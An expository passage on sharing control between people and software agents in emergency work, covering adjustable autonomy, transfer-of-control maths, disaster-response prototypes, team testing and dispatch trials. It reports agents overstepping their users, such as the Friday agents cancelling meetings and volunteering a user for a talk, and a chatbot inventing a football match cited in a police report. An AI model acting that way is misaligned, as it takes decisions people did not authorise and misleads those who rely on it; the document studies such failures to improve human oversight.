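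At first, Friday learned from examples. It recorded a dozen facts about each decision, along with what the user wanted, and built one decision tree for what to do and another for whether to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other attendees waited in the meeting room. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself.

This worked better, but once the system ran around the clock, the agents made some embarrassing mistakes. One cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another reached the time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it was correctly applying a learned rule that did not factor in the inconvenience to everyone else. A fourth volunteered its user for a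 presentation he did not want to give.

An agent that waited indefinitely for the human to decide ignored the harm the delay did to other people. The time limit reduced that harm, but gave the decision back to an agent that might make it badly. Scerri and colleagues replaced both with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers that can also include changes to the team's arrangements. They write H for giving the decision to the human, A for giving it to the agent, and D for a change that allows more time, such as delaying the meeting. H(5)A gives the human five minutes before the agent decides. In HDHA, the agent asks the human, delays the meeting, asks again and finally decides.

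To choose a sequence, the agent considers how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the person will probably answer, how much waiting harms the team, and the benefits and drawbacks of changing the arrangements. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. The best sequence depends on the situation. For example, users took five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computer but an hour on a handheld device, so Friday had to change its strategy when its user left the office. The researchers also made each delay of a meeting weigh against delaying it again, and they prohibited a fourth delay.

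Users wanted some say in when control passed between them and the software agent, Friday. Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool for forbidding particular actions, and some used it to stop Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime or from acting without asking when they were in their offices.

About ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents' decisions were consistently sensible, but they were among the users themselves, and an office can recover from mistakes that a dispatch centre cannot. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) later applied the strategies to many drones and a few people.

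### How long to wait for an answer

In the simplest strategy of this kind, the agent asks a person to decide and takes the decision back after a time *T*. A special case of Scerri and colleagues' model gives the best value of *T*.

Let a person's decision be worth *H* and the agent's *A*, and let a delay of *t* minutes cost *W*(*t*), all in the same units. The person answers at a constant rate *r* per minute, so the probability that she has not answered by time *t* is e^(−*rt*). The expected value of waiting until *T* is

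*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *r* e^(−*rt*) [*H* − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + e^(−*rT*) [*A* − *W*(*T*)]

The integral covers answers that arrive before *T*. The last term covers the case in which no answer arrives and the agent decides. Differentiating with respect to *T* gives

*V*′(*T*) = e^(−*rT*) [*r*(*H* − *A*) − *W*′(*T*)]

The value is therefore highest when

*W*′(*T*) = *r*(*H* − *A*)

provided that each further minute of delay costs more than the one before. The left side is what a little more waiting costs at time *T*. The right side is what it gains, which is the chance of an answer multiplied by how much better the person's decision would be.

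Suppose the agent in the flood room asks the coordinator whether the last free boat should go to a school or a care home. For illustration, say she answers at a rate of 0.5 per minute (two minutes on average), her decision is worth 10 points, the agent's is worth 6, and a delay of *t* minutes loses *W* = 0.25*t*² points. Then *W*′(*T*) = 0.5*T* and *r*(*H* − *A*) = 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the agent should wait *T* = 4 minutes before deciding itself. There is an 86 per cent chance that she will answer within that time. This strategy is worth 8.27 points on average, compared with 6 if the agent decides at once and 8 if it waits for as long as she takes.

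The best waiting time changes a great deal with the situation.

| Change to the example | How long the agent should wait |
|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes |
| The agent's decision is worth 1 point instead of 6 | 9 minutes |
| Delay costs four times as much | 1 minute |
| The coordinator is out with a crew and takes an hour on average to answer | 8 seconds |

A fixed five-minute limit would work well in the original example, where it is worth 8.25 points. When the coordinator is out of the room, the same limit is worth only 0.4 points, because the agent nearly always waits the full five minutes and then has to decide anyway. Deciding at once would be worth 6 points.

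If each minute of delay costs the same, the two sides of the rule never cross, so the agent should either decide immediately or leave the decision with the person indefinitely, depending on which side is larger. Scerri and colleagues likewise conclude that even a large total cost of waiting does not justify taking a decision back if the cost is not accelerating and the person is still as likely to answer.

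The agent may also be able to gain time. Suppose that after four minutes it can send the boat to refuel, which loses one point but restarts the penalty for delay from zero. Asking for another four minutes is then worth 8.27 − 1 = 7.27 points, compared with 6 for deciding now. The four points already lost to delay are lost whichever it chooses. If the coordinator has left the room, the agent loses the extra point and gains almost nothing. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of their model, where gaining time helps most when the person is neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer soon.

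The rule's weakest assumption is that *r* is constant. A coordinator who has been silent for four minutes is more likely to be away than she was when the agent first asked, so the agent should usually lower its estimate of *r* and take over earlier. The rule also needs an accurate value for *A*. If the agent's mistake could kill someone, *A* may be far below zero, and designers should require approval however long the person takes, instead of relying on the rule to make the agent wait long enough.

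### Human-agent collectives

The Electric Elves mostly passed decisions between one agent and its user. *Human-Agent Collectives*, by Jennings and colleagues (2014), describes a wider arrangement, the human-agent collective, in which groups of people and agents form and dissolve as the work requires and neither side is always in charge. Such a collective has four elements. The first is flexible autonomy, which means that agents sometimes act alone and sometimes under close human guidance. The second is agile teaming, in which groups come together for a goal and then disband. The third is incentive engineering, which means designing rewards so that what people and agents have reason to do adds up to a good result. The fourth is an information infrastructure that lets people check and audit what they are told.

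ORCHID, a five-year research project, used these ideas to build HAC-ER, a prototype disaster response system. *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes its design, which follows the command levels that many emergency services use. Silver commanders at headquarters allocate resources and tasks, and Bronze responders carry out the work on the ground.

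In one part of HAC-ER, volunteers label reports from the public, and a program combines the labels into a heat map of likely emergencies. The program estimates how reliable each source is and fills in places with no reports. A second map shows where its estimates are most uncertain, and people can use it to decide where to take over, for example by having the commander send a drone or a crew to look. Ramchurn and colleagues tested the method on reports from the 2010 Haiti earthquake. With 65 per cent of the reports, its error was below 0.1 on a standard measure. However, they measured error against a related model's output from the full set, not against a record of where people had needed help. Volunteers also used the method after the 2015 Nepal earthquake.

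Another part of the program manages the drones, which divide the search tasks among themselves. If a Silver operator assigns a drone to a task, the program keeps that assignment and rearranges the others around it. A Bronze operator can take over a drone from a tablet to examine something closely, or ground it in bad weather. The Silver operator's screen then marks the drone as under manual control. In laboratory studies, operators with the program did better than those who assigned every drone by hand. The program was particularly useful after drones dropped out, but some operators relied on it too much.

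Crews are harder to assign than drones because they can refuse tasks. HAC-ER's planning agent estimates how likely each responder is to reject a task and prepares alternatives for different combinations of refusals. It also limits how often a responder can reject a plan in one round, so that the team agrees in time. A provenance record connects all the parts of HAC-ER.

### Field trials of a planning agent

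*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, by Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, reports a test of the crew planner in an outdoor game on a university campus. A virtual radioactive cloud spread over a 400-by-400-metre area while players with phones tried to carry virtual targets to safety. Each player was a medic, soldier, firefighter or transporter, and each target needed two players with the right pair of roles. Only headquarters could see the whole cloud. The researchers ran two half-hour sessions with each of two versions of the system.

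In the first version, the planner sent assignments straight to the players, who could accept or reject them. Headquarters watched and could intervene only by text message. In the second version, headquarters asked for a plan when it wanted one. It could edit the plan or tell the planner to keep certain assignments, and the players saw the plan only after headquarters approved it. Players could still object, but headquarters made the final decision.

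| | Planner instructs players directly | Headquarters approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Assignments accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Assignments completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 71.8% | 70% |

With headquarters in charge, players accepted and completed a much larger share of assignments, but the teams rescued about the same share of targets. The main gain was fewer wasted instructions. This matters because every abandoned instruction takes up somebody's attention, but it is a smaller benefit than the completion rates suggest.

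The comparison also has weaknesses. The second version had a different planning algorithm and a better phone display, which showed the task on a map. In pilot tests without headquarters approval, the new algorithm alone reduced rejections from eight to none. Fischer and colleagues say that the display changes and the use of different participants for each version may have affected the results. They report that both differences are statistically significant, but they tested the assignments as if each were independent, when all of them came from only four sessions.

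Comparing instructions within the first version is more informative, because the planner and the display stayed the same throughout. When a pair had just finished a task and the planner gave the same two players another, they complied 21 times out of 23 (91 per cent). Compliance was 50 per cent when players had finished a task but were told to find new partners, and 22 per cent when the instruction interrupted a task. Players followed only one of the 17 instructions to join someone far away.

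Video recordings show why. Two players were walking to a target when the planner told one of them to join somebody else, and seconds later to join a third person. His partner asked, "Do they know we are already on the task?" They argued, then the reassigned player walked off towards his new teammate, and his partner followed because he had no task of his own. Another player spent two minutes finding her assigned teammate, who by then had a different assignment. Whenever a player rejected an assignment, the planner also recalculated the plan for everyone, so distant players saw their tasks change for no apparent reason.

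The planner minimised walking distance but ignored the disruption of breaking up a pair. A planning agent could avoid much of this disruption by holding new instructions until a team finishes its task, and interrupting only when the gain is large. In the second version, the person at headquarters kept teams on their tasks. Once, two players set off for a target without both pressing "accept", so the planner treated them as free and proposed a different task. The person at headquarters saw them moving towards the target on the map and told the planner to keep the original assignment.

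Human control did not always help. At the start of one session, a player at headquarters called the plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud. Two responders died in the game, and the teams completed only one of the three new assignments. At other times headquarters approved plans quickly without discussion, and some of these plans broke up teams unnecessarily. The planner did not explain its choices or give feedback on changes to them. Fischer and colleagues suggest that it could simulate the consequences of an edited plan before headquarters sends it.

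Ramchurn and colleagues evaluated HAC-ER as a whole only through focus groups with disaster response experts, academics and volunteers. The experts disliked its dependence on mobile networks, which a disaster may disable, and wanted to be able to use voice and other channels. A team that passes control by phone therefore needs a rule for who controls each function when the connection fails.

### Handing over a routine or an aim

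People can also agree in advance on what they will hand over. Miller and Parasuraman proposed in 2007 that a controller delegate work to automation by calling a "play" from a playbook, as a sports team does. A play is a named routine in which everyone's part is already set. In the flood room, "sweep" might mean that two boats check every house in a street, report at each corner, stay out of fast-moving water, and return the decision to the coordinator if either boat loses contact (illustrative). When she calls the play, she hands over several functions and sets the conditions for taking them back.

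Plays combine the speed of an adaptive division with the clarity of an adjustable one, because a person starts the change but does not have to explain it under pressure. They work only for foreseen situations, and people have to practise them. Neerincx and colleagues recommend rehearsing them in simulated scenarios. They also suggest work agreements that set out in advance how much an agent may do alone and what it must report. The team can adjust these agreements as conditions change. Neerincx and colleagues based their advice on published research and two expert workshops, and did not test it on working teams.

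In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the human role moves from control towards command as machines become more autonomous. They take the distinction from Australian military doctrine, in which command comprises responsibility, authority and accountability, along with making decisions and leading. Control is authority over part of what others do, and concerns how they carry out orders. Many proposals for governing autonomous weapons call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that still has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues consider the concept too narrow for military use because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage them closely.

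One model for dividing control is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve the result. A flood coordinator might tell an agent to evacuate Mill Lane by six o'clock with no more than three boats, and let the agent assign the boats. She would then make one decision, the one she understands best, instead of thirty.

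The difficulty is that an order leaves much unsaid. Human subordinates who smelled gas in Mill Lane would probably stop, because they know why the coordinator wants the street emptied. Mission command relies on this shared understanding and on trust based on competence. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. Their fictional scenario illustrates how the proposal might work but is not evidence that it does.

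Command alone would also give a person little protection from an agent that pursues the stated aim in a bad way. The order needs to name the events that return a decision to her, and she needs enough time to make it. Neerincx and colleagues similarly say that meaningful human control depends on when people decide and how long they have, as well as on who decides. They advise planning in advance when people will intervene, especially for decisions with serious ethical consequences.

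### What a handover costs

A person who hands over a function loses track of it, as Bainbridge warned. Ramchurn and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Goodrich and colleagues in which letting a team of agents allocate its own tasks reduced the operator's workload but led the operator to neglect the team. A coordinator who has ignored crew assignments for an hour will not know which crews are tired or why one of them turned back. The agent can help by giving the person a short list of its recent decisions, decisions still open and anything it was unsure about. It should do this before the transfer if it can, because an emergency leaves little time for reading, as US Patriot missile crews found in 2003.

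Mode confusion occurs when someone is mistaken about who has control or what the automation is set to do. The coordinator may think the agent is assigning crews while the agent is waiting for her, so nobody sends a boat. If both are assigning crews, they may send two. One simple remedy is HAC-ER's label on manually controlled drones. Another is to leave a function with its current holder until the new one confirms the transfer. This does not work when the agent takes a decision back because the coordinator has not responded. The screen should therefore show a countdown, and the countdown should stop when she opens the question so that the agent does not act while she is typing her answer.

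Frequent switching makes these problems worse. In a 2010 study by Cummings and colleagues, operators supervising drones performed worse when the system prompted them to replan too often. Ramchurn and colleagues cite this finding, and HAC-ER's designers responded to it by letting the operator decide when to replan.

A short peak in work may not justify a handover. Suppose, for illustration, that assigning crews takes 60 per cent of the coordinator's time during a peak. Handing the function to the agent takes her one minute, and taking it back takes two because she has to catch up. The two transfers take three minutes in total, so the handover saves her time only if the peak lasts longer than 3/0.6 = 5 minutes.

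The trigger for returning a function to a person should differ from the trigger for the agent taking it. If the agent took over when the coordinator had 30 unread messages and handed back at 29, a single message could switch control back and forth. If it handed back at 15 instead, she would have to clear half the queue first, and she would get the function back when she had time to catch up on it.

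## Testing the team before relying on it

Rules for passing control depend on measurements, such as how quickly the coordinator answers and how good the agent's decisions are. Testing the agent alone is a poor way to get them, because an agent can do well by itself and badly in a team. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) evaluated a program that piloted a simulated drone. In 120 test runs with simple software standing in for its teammates, it averaged 889 points out of 1,000. Inexperienced human pilots later averaged 765. When the program flew with two real people, it averaged 608.

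An agent's accuracy leaves out what people do with its output. Suppose the agent is right in a share *a* of cases, the team ends up right in a share *k* of those, and the team corrects a share *c* of the agent's mistakes. Then

share of cases the team gets right = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*

In an illustrative example, an agent is right 95 per cent of the time, but its mistakes are plausible and the team corrects only 20 per cent of them. If the team keeps 98 per cent of the agent's correct answers, it is right in 93.1 + 1.0 = 94.1 per cent of cases. A second agent is right only 90 per cent of the time, but its mistakes are obvious and the team corrects 70 per cent of them. If the team again keeps 98 per cent of the correct answers, it is right in 88.2 + 7.0 = 95.2 per cent of cases. A supplier can measure the agent's accuracy (*a*), but the organisation must test the agent with its own staff to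 measure how often they keep its correct answers (*k*) and correct its mistakes (*c*).

### A test procedure

The flood room could replay messages from past floods for which the testers have already worked out the right decisions. The test would need six kinds of run.

| Run | What the testers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Switch the agent off | How good the staff already are |
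| Agent alone | Run the agent on the same messages and hide its output | Whether it errs on the same messages as the staff |
| Together | Let the staff use the agent as planned | Whether the team beats the better of the two |
| Planted errors | Insert mistakes, such as a boat route along a closed road | How many the staff catch |
| Agent cut off | Stop the agent mid-task without warning | How long the staff take to notice and catch up |
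| Overload | Double the rate of messages | Which functions fail first |

Staff remember a flood they have already worked through, so the testers need several scenarios of similar difficulty. Half the teams should start with the agent and half without it. Otherwise, improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the agent, as may have happened in the first DASH experiment.

Planted errors should copy mistakes the agent made on old messages. They should also be fairly rare, because people who expect an error every few minutes check more than they would at work. But a test with only a few errors is weak evidence, since by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for hidden messages, a team that catches all 20 planted errors could still miss up to 15 per cent of such errors.

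In each run, the testers should measure missed items, decision time, awareness and workload, and count missed items separately from overall accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a model that correctly judged the urgency of 60.8 per cent of calls, compared with 47.6 per cent for call-centre specialists. The model overestimated the urgency of far fewer calls, but it underestimated 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.7 per cent for the specialists. A centre that looked only at accuracy would not notice that a larger number of seriously ill patients were waiting.

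Testers should measure decision time from when a message arrives to when the order answering it is given, and should examine the slowest tenth of decisions as closely as the average. To measure awareness, they can pause the exercise, cover the screens and ask which roads are closed and which crews are free. To measure workload, they can use a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index.

Asking staff whether they like the agent is no substitute for these measures. In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), a study of simulated bomb disposal, a team's performance had no significant effect on how it rated its AI adviser.

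### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose a trial compares two groups of cases, one handled with the agent and one without. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from a success rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose the flood room's staff deal correctly with 90 per cent of messages about trapped people, and the managers hope the agent will raise this to 95 per cent. Each group needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475)/0.0025, or about 432 such messages, for a total of 864. If one message in 200 concerns a trapped person, a room receiving 240 messages an hour gets 1.2 such messages an hour. The trial would therefore take 720 hours of flooding, or sixty twelve-hour shifts.

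A single control room handles too few incidents to detect changes in rarer events. Detecting a fall in fatal mistakes from two to one per 1,000 incidents would take about 23,500 incidents in each group. The formula also assumes that incidents are independent. A tired coordinator may make several mistakes in one shift, so a real trial needs more incidents than the formula gives.

### What the dispatch trials found

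Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. They found 18, excluding conference papers and preprints. In 11 of these, researchers developed a model from past records and tested it on data from the same source. None of the 11 tested the model on independently collected data, such as records from another dispatch centre, which is called external validation. None checked calibration, the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, either. A centre needs to know how accurate those probabilities are before it sets an alert threshold by comparing harms.

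Testing a model on stored calls leaves many questions unanswered, as a study from Bergen shows. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 2,980 past calls, using the audio together with hospital and prescription records. The model detected 81.0 per cent of strokes and correctly ruled out stroke in 79.6 per cent of other calls. It also detected 9 of 14 strokes that the operators had missed, which helps a team more than detecting strokes the operators would have caught anyway. It ruled out stroke in 9 of 41 calls that the operators had wrongly treated as strokes.

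Strokes accounted for 684 of the study's 2,980 calls, or 23 per cent, but they are much rarer in practice. Bergen's centre takes about 56,000 emergency calls a year, and the study's figures suggest that roughly 420 of these, less than 1 per cent, concern strokes that no doctor has yet assessed. At that rate, the model would raise about 340 true alerts and 11,300 false ones a year, so only about 3 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Iversen and colleagues had not yet tuned the threshold, and they call the evaluation exploratory.

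Only two of the 18 studies were randomised trials, and together they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. In the Copenhagen trial, Blomberg and colleagues found no significant gain from cardiac arrest alerts. The other trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), was about choosing which patient gets the next free ambulance.

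The trial ran at two Swedish dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024 and covered 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients. The software randomly either marked the patient with the highest predicted risk or showed nothing. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls, then chose. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved the worst, or tied for the worst.

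| How the choice was made | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the tool | 68.3% |
| Always following the tool | 72.2% |

The last figure in the table, which Spangler and colleagues calculated after the trial, completes the comparison between people, agent and team that the test procedure calls for. The dispatchers did better with the tool than without it, but worse than the tool would have done alone, which is the usual pattern in the meta-analyses of Vaccaro and colleagues. The dispatchers followed 80.9 per cent of the tool's recommendations, and when they departed from them, their choices were on average worse than what the tool had recommended.

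The tool also showed whether its confidence in each recommendation was high or low. High-confidence recommendations were right 78.5 per cent of the time and low-confidence ones 67.4 per cent, but the dispatchers followed both about equally often (81.7 and 80.3 per cent). Training them to use the confidence rating would therefore be a sensible next step.

The improvement from 62.5 to 68.3 per cent is only weak evidence that the tool helps. It was barely significant (*P* = .047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs could make it non-significant. The group with the tool had more situations (660, against 585), possibly because some dispatchers repeated the comparison when the software showed them nothing. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias.

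The study was also too small. The researchers planned to collect about 1,500 situations to detect a rise from 65.3 to 70.3 per cent, but stopped at 1,245, after nearly four years, so that the results could go into a doctoral thesis. By the formula above, detecting that rise requires about 1,370 situations in each group, or 2,740 in total.

### A software pilot that did not volunteer information

The drone experiment by Cooke and colleagues shows where a capable agent can fail its team. Each team had a pilot, a navigator and a photographer, who communicated by typed messages. For each target, the navigator had to describe it to the pilot, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer had to report when the picture was good. The pilot was a software agent in ten teams, a novice human in ten, and in the other ten an experimenter who followed a script for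 requesting and passing on information at the right moment. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates within the team | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests within the team | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

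The difference in mission score between the software and novice teams was not statistically significant. McNeese, Demir and colleagues' later article on the experiment, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), concludes that the software teams did as well as novice teams over a whole mission but handled individual targets less efficiently.

The lower rows of the table suggest why. In a well-coordinated team, people send what a colleague will need before the colleague asks. The software teams sent fewer updates, and their members more often had to repeat a request. In the novice teams, questions about what others were doing fell from 14.2 to 7.4 over the five missions, perhaps because people had learned what to send and when. The software teams started with fewer such questions, but the number did not fall (5.5 and 5.8).

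These counts cover whole teams, so part of the silence may have come from the people. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues similarly found that when pairs worked under degraded conditions, unprompted sharing and trust rose if both partners were human and fell if one was an AI. An agent that volunteers no information may therefore lead its teammates to share less when the team needs them to share more.

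The software pilot could also process only fairly regular English, so the researchers gave its teammates example sentences to follow. A current language model would have far less trouble with their typing, but it could still fail to mention that a boat is low on fuel until somebody asks. Testers in the flood room can list the facts each person will need and record whether the agent supplied each one unprompted, on request or not at all.

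In four of the software teams' 50 missions, the pilot stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it clearly and on time. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores from these missions as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That is defensible in a study of coordination, but an organisation deciding whether to use the agent should count these missions as failures, which gives a failure rate of 8 per cent.

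### Advising agents in simulated rescues

DARPA's programme Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) tested agents in a less demanding role: they watched a team of people and sent it written advice, but did none of the rescue work. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's third study, in which 113 teams searched a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Each team had a medic, an engineer and a transporter, who had to find victims, treat them and carry them to the right place in two 17-minute missions. New rubble fell during the first mission, and the team's shared map failed during the second. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human one, and 84 had one of six AI advisers.

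Bendell and colleagues found that the AI advisers strongly helped teams that seemed to have low potential, based on their surveys and early play. This is plausible, since such teams have more to gain from a reminder, but the analysis of the most and least promising teams covered only 53 teams.

The content of the agents' messages seems to have mattered. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, found that teams scored higher when more of the messages they received shared information, such as the location of a victim (a correlation of 0.32), or reported progress (0.25). Teams scored lower when more of the messages were encouragement (−0.24). Yet 30 per cent of all messages were encouragement and only 3 per cent shared information. One team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. The agents may have encouraged struggling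 teams more, so the correlation does not prove that encouragement did harm, but repeating a message that often seems unlikely to have helped anyone find a victim.

A reanalysis makes the comparison with unadvised teams look less reliable. In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) grouped the missions by how the teams talked. With any of the six AI advisers, teams' talk changed over a mission in a different way than it did in unadvised teams, while teams with a human adviser did not differ measurably from unadvised ones. Of the 28 unadvised missions, 16 fell into the three best-scoring groups and none into the worst. The researchers conclude that the unadvised teams were stronger to begin with. However, they judged the teams by their talk during the missions, when the advisers were already at work, so poor advice could explain part of the gap. Testers can avoid this doubt by scoring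 every team on a practice mission before any agent joins.

In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), Adam Fouse, whose company Aptima worked on the programme, called AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "a bit limited".

### Newer team experiments and language models

Some later advisers have done better. In *Socratic*, Seo, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a coach that intervenes when two teammates understand the task differently. In two experiments with pairs, it improved performance with few interruptions. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), drone operators searched more ground with an advising agent than without one.

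People's beliefs about an agent can also change the result. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly played an AI teammate. Teams with this supposed AI did worse than teams that knew all their members were human, and the gap grew as the task became harder. In *When robots reshape teams*, a search-and-rescue experiment, mission commanders trusted a navigator less when the team included a robot. Those teams found 4.2 victims on average, compared with 4.7 for all-human teams, a difference that could be due to chance. Testers therefore have to use the staff who will work with the agent, and tell them what they will be told on duty.

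Researchers have tested language models mainly on scenarios and simulated people. Lee and colleagues found two such studies in dispatch. In one, GPT-4o Mini, a small and now dated model, matched paramedics' choice of which ambulance request should take priority in 76.5 per cent of cases, and in 93.8 per cent of cases where the paramedics were unanimous. In the other, language-model agents simulated conversations between dispatchers and callers, and physicians judged the advice appropriate in 91 per cent of cases. Neither study measured how a working dispatcher performs with the model.

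Language models can also simulate the whole team. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) compares the behaviour of simulated three-member rescue teams with human data from ASIST. The researchers set up the simulated participants using average traits and outcomes from the human ones, so some of the resemblance was built in. Such teams can help find out whether a flood scenario is impossible or too easy before 20 staff spend a day on it, but they cannot show how many planted errors a tired coordinator will miss.

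### From exercises to real emergencies

Simulation is good at revealing how a team can fail. Testers can simulate a burst embankment, repeat it with another design, and stop the agent at the worst moment without endangering anyone. Outdoor exercises reveal more failures. In one, the HAC-ER crew planner separated partners who were already walking to a target.

Testing is much worse at predicting how often the team will fail in service. Most participants in these experiments were not emergency staff, they worked together for several hours at most, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. A seven-hour session like the drone experiment cannot reveal the loss of skill that Bainbridge expected after months of monitoring. An exercise also includes only the surprises its designers thought of.

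An organisation can close part of this gap in stages. It can first run the agent silently on live messages, which would expose problems such as the overloaded servers in Copenhagen. It can then run exercises with planted errors, and after that try the agent on a real function where mistakes would do limited harm. The Swedish trial limited the possible harm by including only low-priority patients and having a committee monitor safety.

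Testing has to continue once the agent is in service. During the Swedish trial, the committee suspected that the model's predictions were getting worse, and the researchers retrained it on newer data. If the flood room uses a language-model agent, it should keep a set of old messages and planted errors that staff have not seen, and retest the team with them after each update from the supplier.

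## Handling use that nobody planned

Tests cover only the functions assigned to an agent, so they miss ad hoc use, which takes three forms. Staff may use a general chatbot that the team has not approved. They may use an approved tool for a function that nobody built or tested it for. Or the person who checks an agent's work may check less and less, until the agent makes the decisions in practice.

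For example, one coordinator in the flood room might paste messages into a chatbot on her own phone. Another might ask the message-sorting agent which streets to evacuate, and a third might approve every crew assignment without reading it. A list of permitted software would exclude the chatbot but would not prevent the other two uses.

### A chatbot in a police briefing

Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group had to decide whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend its match at Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. The group relied mainly on evidence from West Midlands Police, some of which came from Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee later saw evidence suggesting that this use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell the chief constable about it (*Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, 2026).

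| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | A police letter to the group describes disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, partly from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group decides that visiting fans may not attend |
| 24 October | The group considers a police report that cites a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham, which never took place |
| 1 December | The chief constable tells the committee that the match came from "social media scraping", and denies that it came from an AI search |
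| 6 January 2026 | He tells the committee that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
| 12 January | He writes to the committee that the match came from Copilot |

The false match first appeared in the report eight days after the original ban, so it did not cause the ban. The IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, says that this report "underpinned" the ban, which does not fit those dates. The report still mattered because the group meant to use it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", as the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), notes in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The letter of 10 October did come before the ban. Police did not repeat the letter's errors in their oral briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended keeping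 the fans out.

Copilot was only one source of error. The report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a match in Paris. Nobody could establish what they had said, because the West Midlands officer at the meeting had thrown away his handwritten notes. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view, had influenced the force's assessment.

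The force had people to validate intelligence, but some of the report's material never passed through them. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report. A ban on Copilot would have prevented the error about the West Ham match but not the one about the 5,000 officers, whereas a proper check could have caught both.

### An approved platform with open-ended functions

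In December 2025, the US Department of War launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models, and announced it in an email to the whole workforce. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the Secretary of War's message describing the launch as "a giant step toward mass AI adoption". The department has cleared staff to enter some sensitive but unclassified information into the platform's version of Google's Gemini, but that clearance doesn't establish which functions the model performs well.

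Staff took up GenAI.mil quickly. The department had 80,000 AI users in December, its chief technology officer said in remarks reported by DefenseScoop (2026), and 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil by June. By the end of August, 1.7 million people in a workforce of about 3 million were using it, according to Fortune (2026).

These figures are a better measure of how many people have tried the platform than of how much they depend on it. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes these people as daily users, but the Department of War (2026) counts people who "have used" the platform, and reports tens of millions of prompts from 1.6 million of them in about six months. Even 99 million prompts would average only 62 per person, or two or three a week. The known uses are mostly office work, such as writing job descriptions and reports to Congress.

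The number of agents is more relevant to ad hoc use. In the same six months, staff deployed hundreds of thousands on the platform. If the total was 200,000, they deployed about 1,100 a day, far too many to test each one with the people who would rely on it. Most may be harmless, but the department's approval of the platform does not show which ones are.

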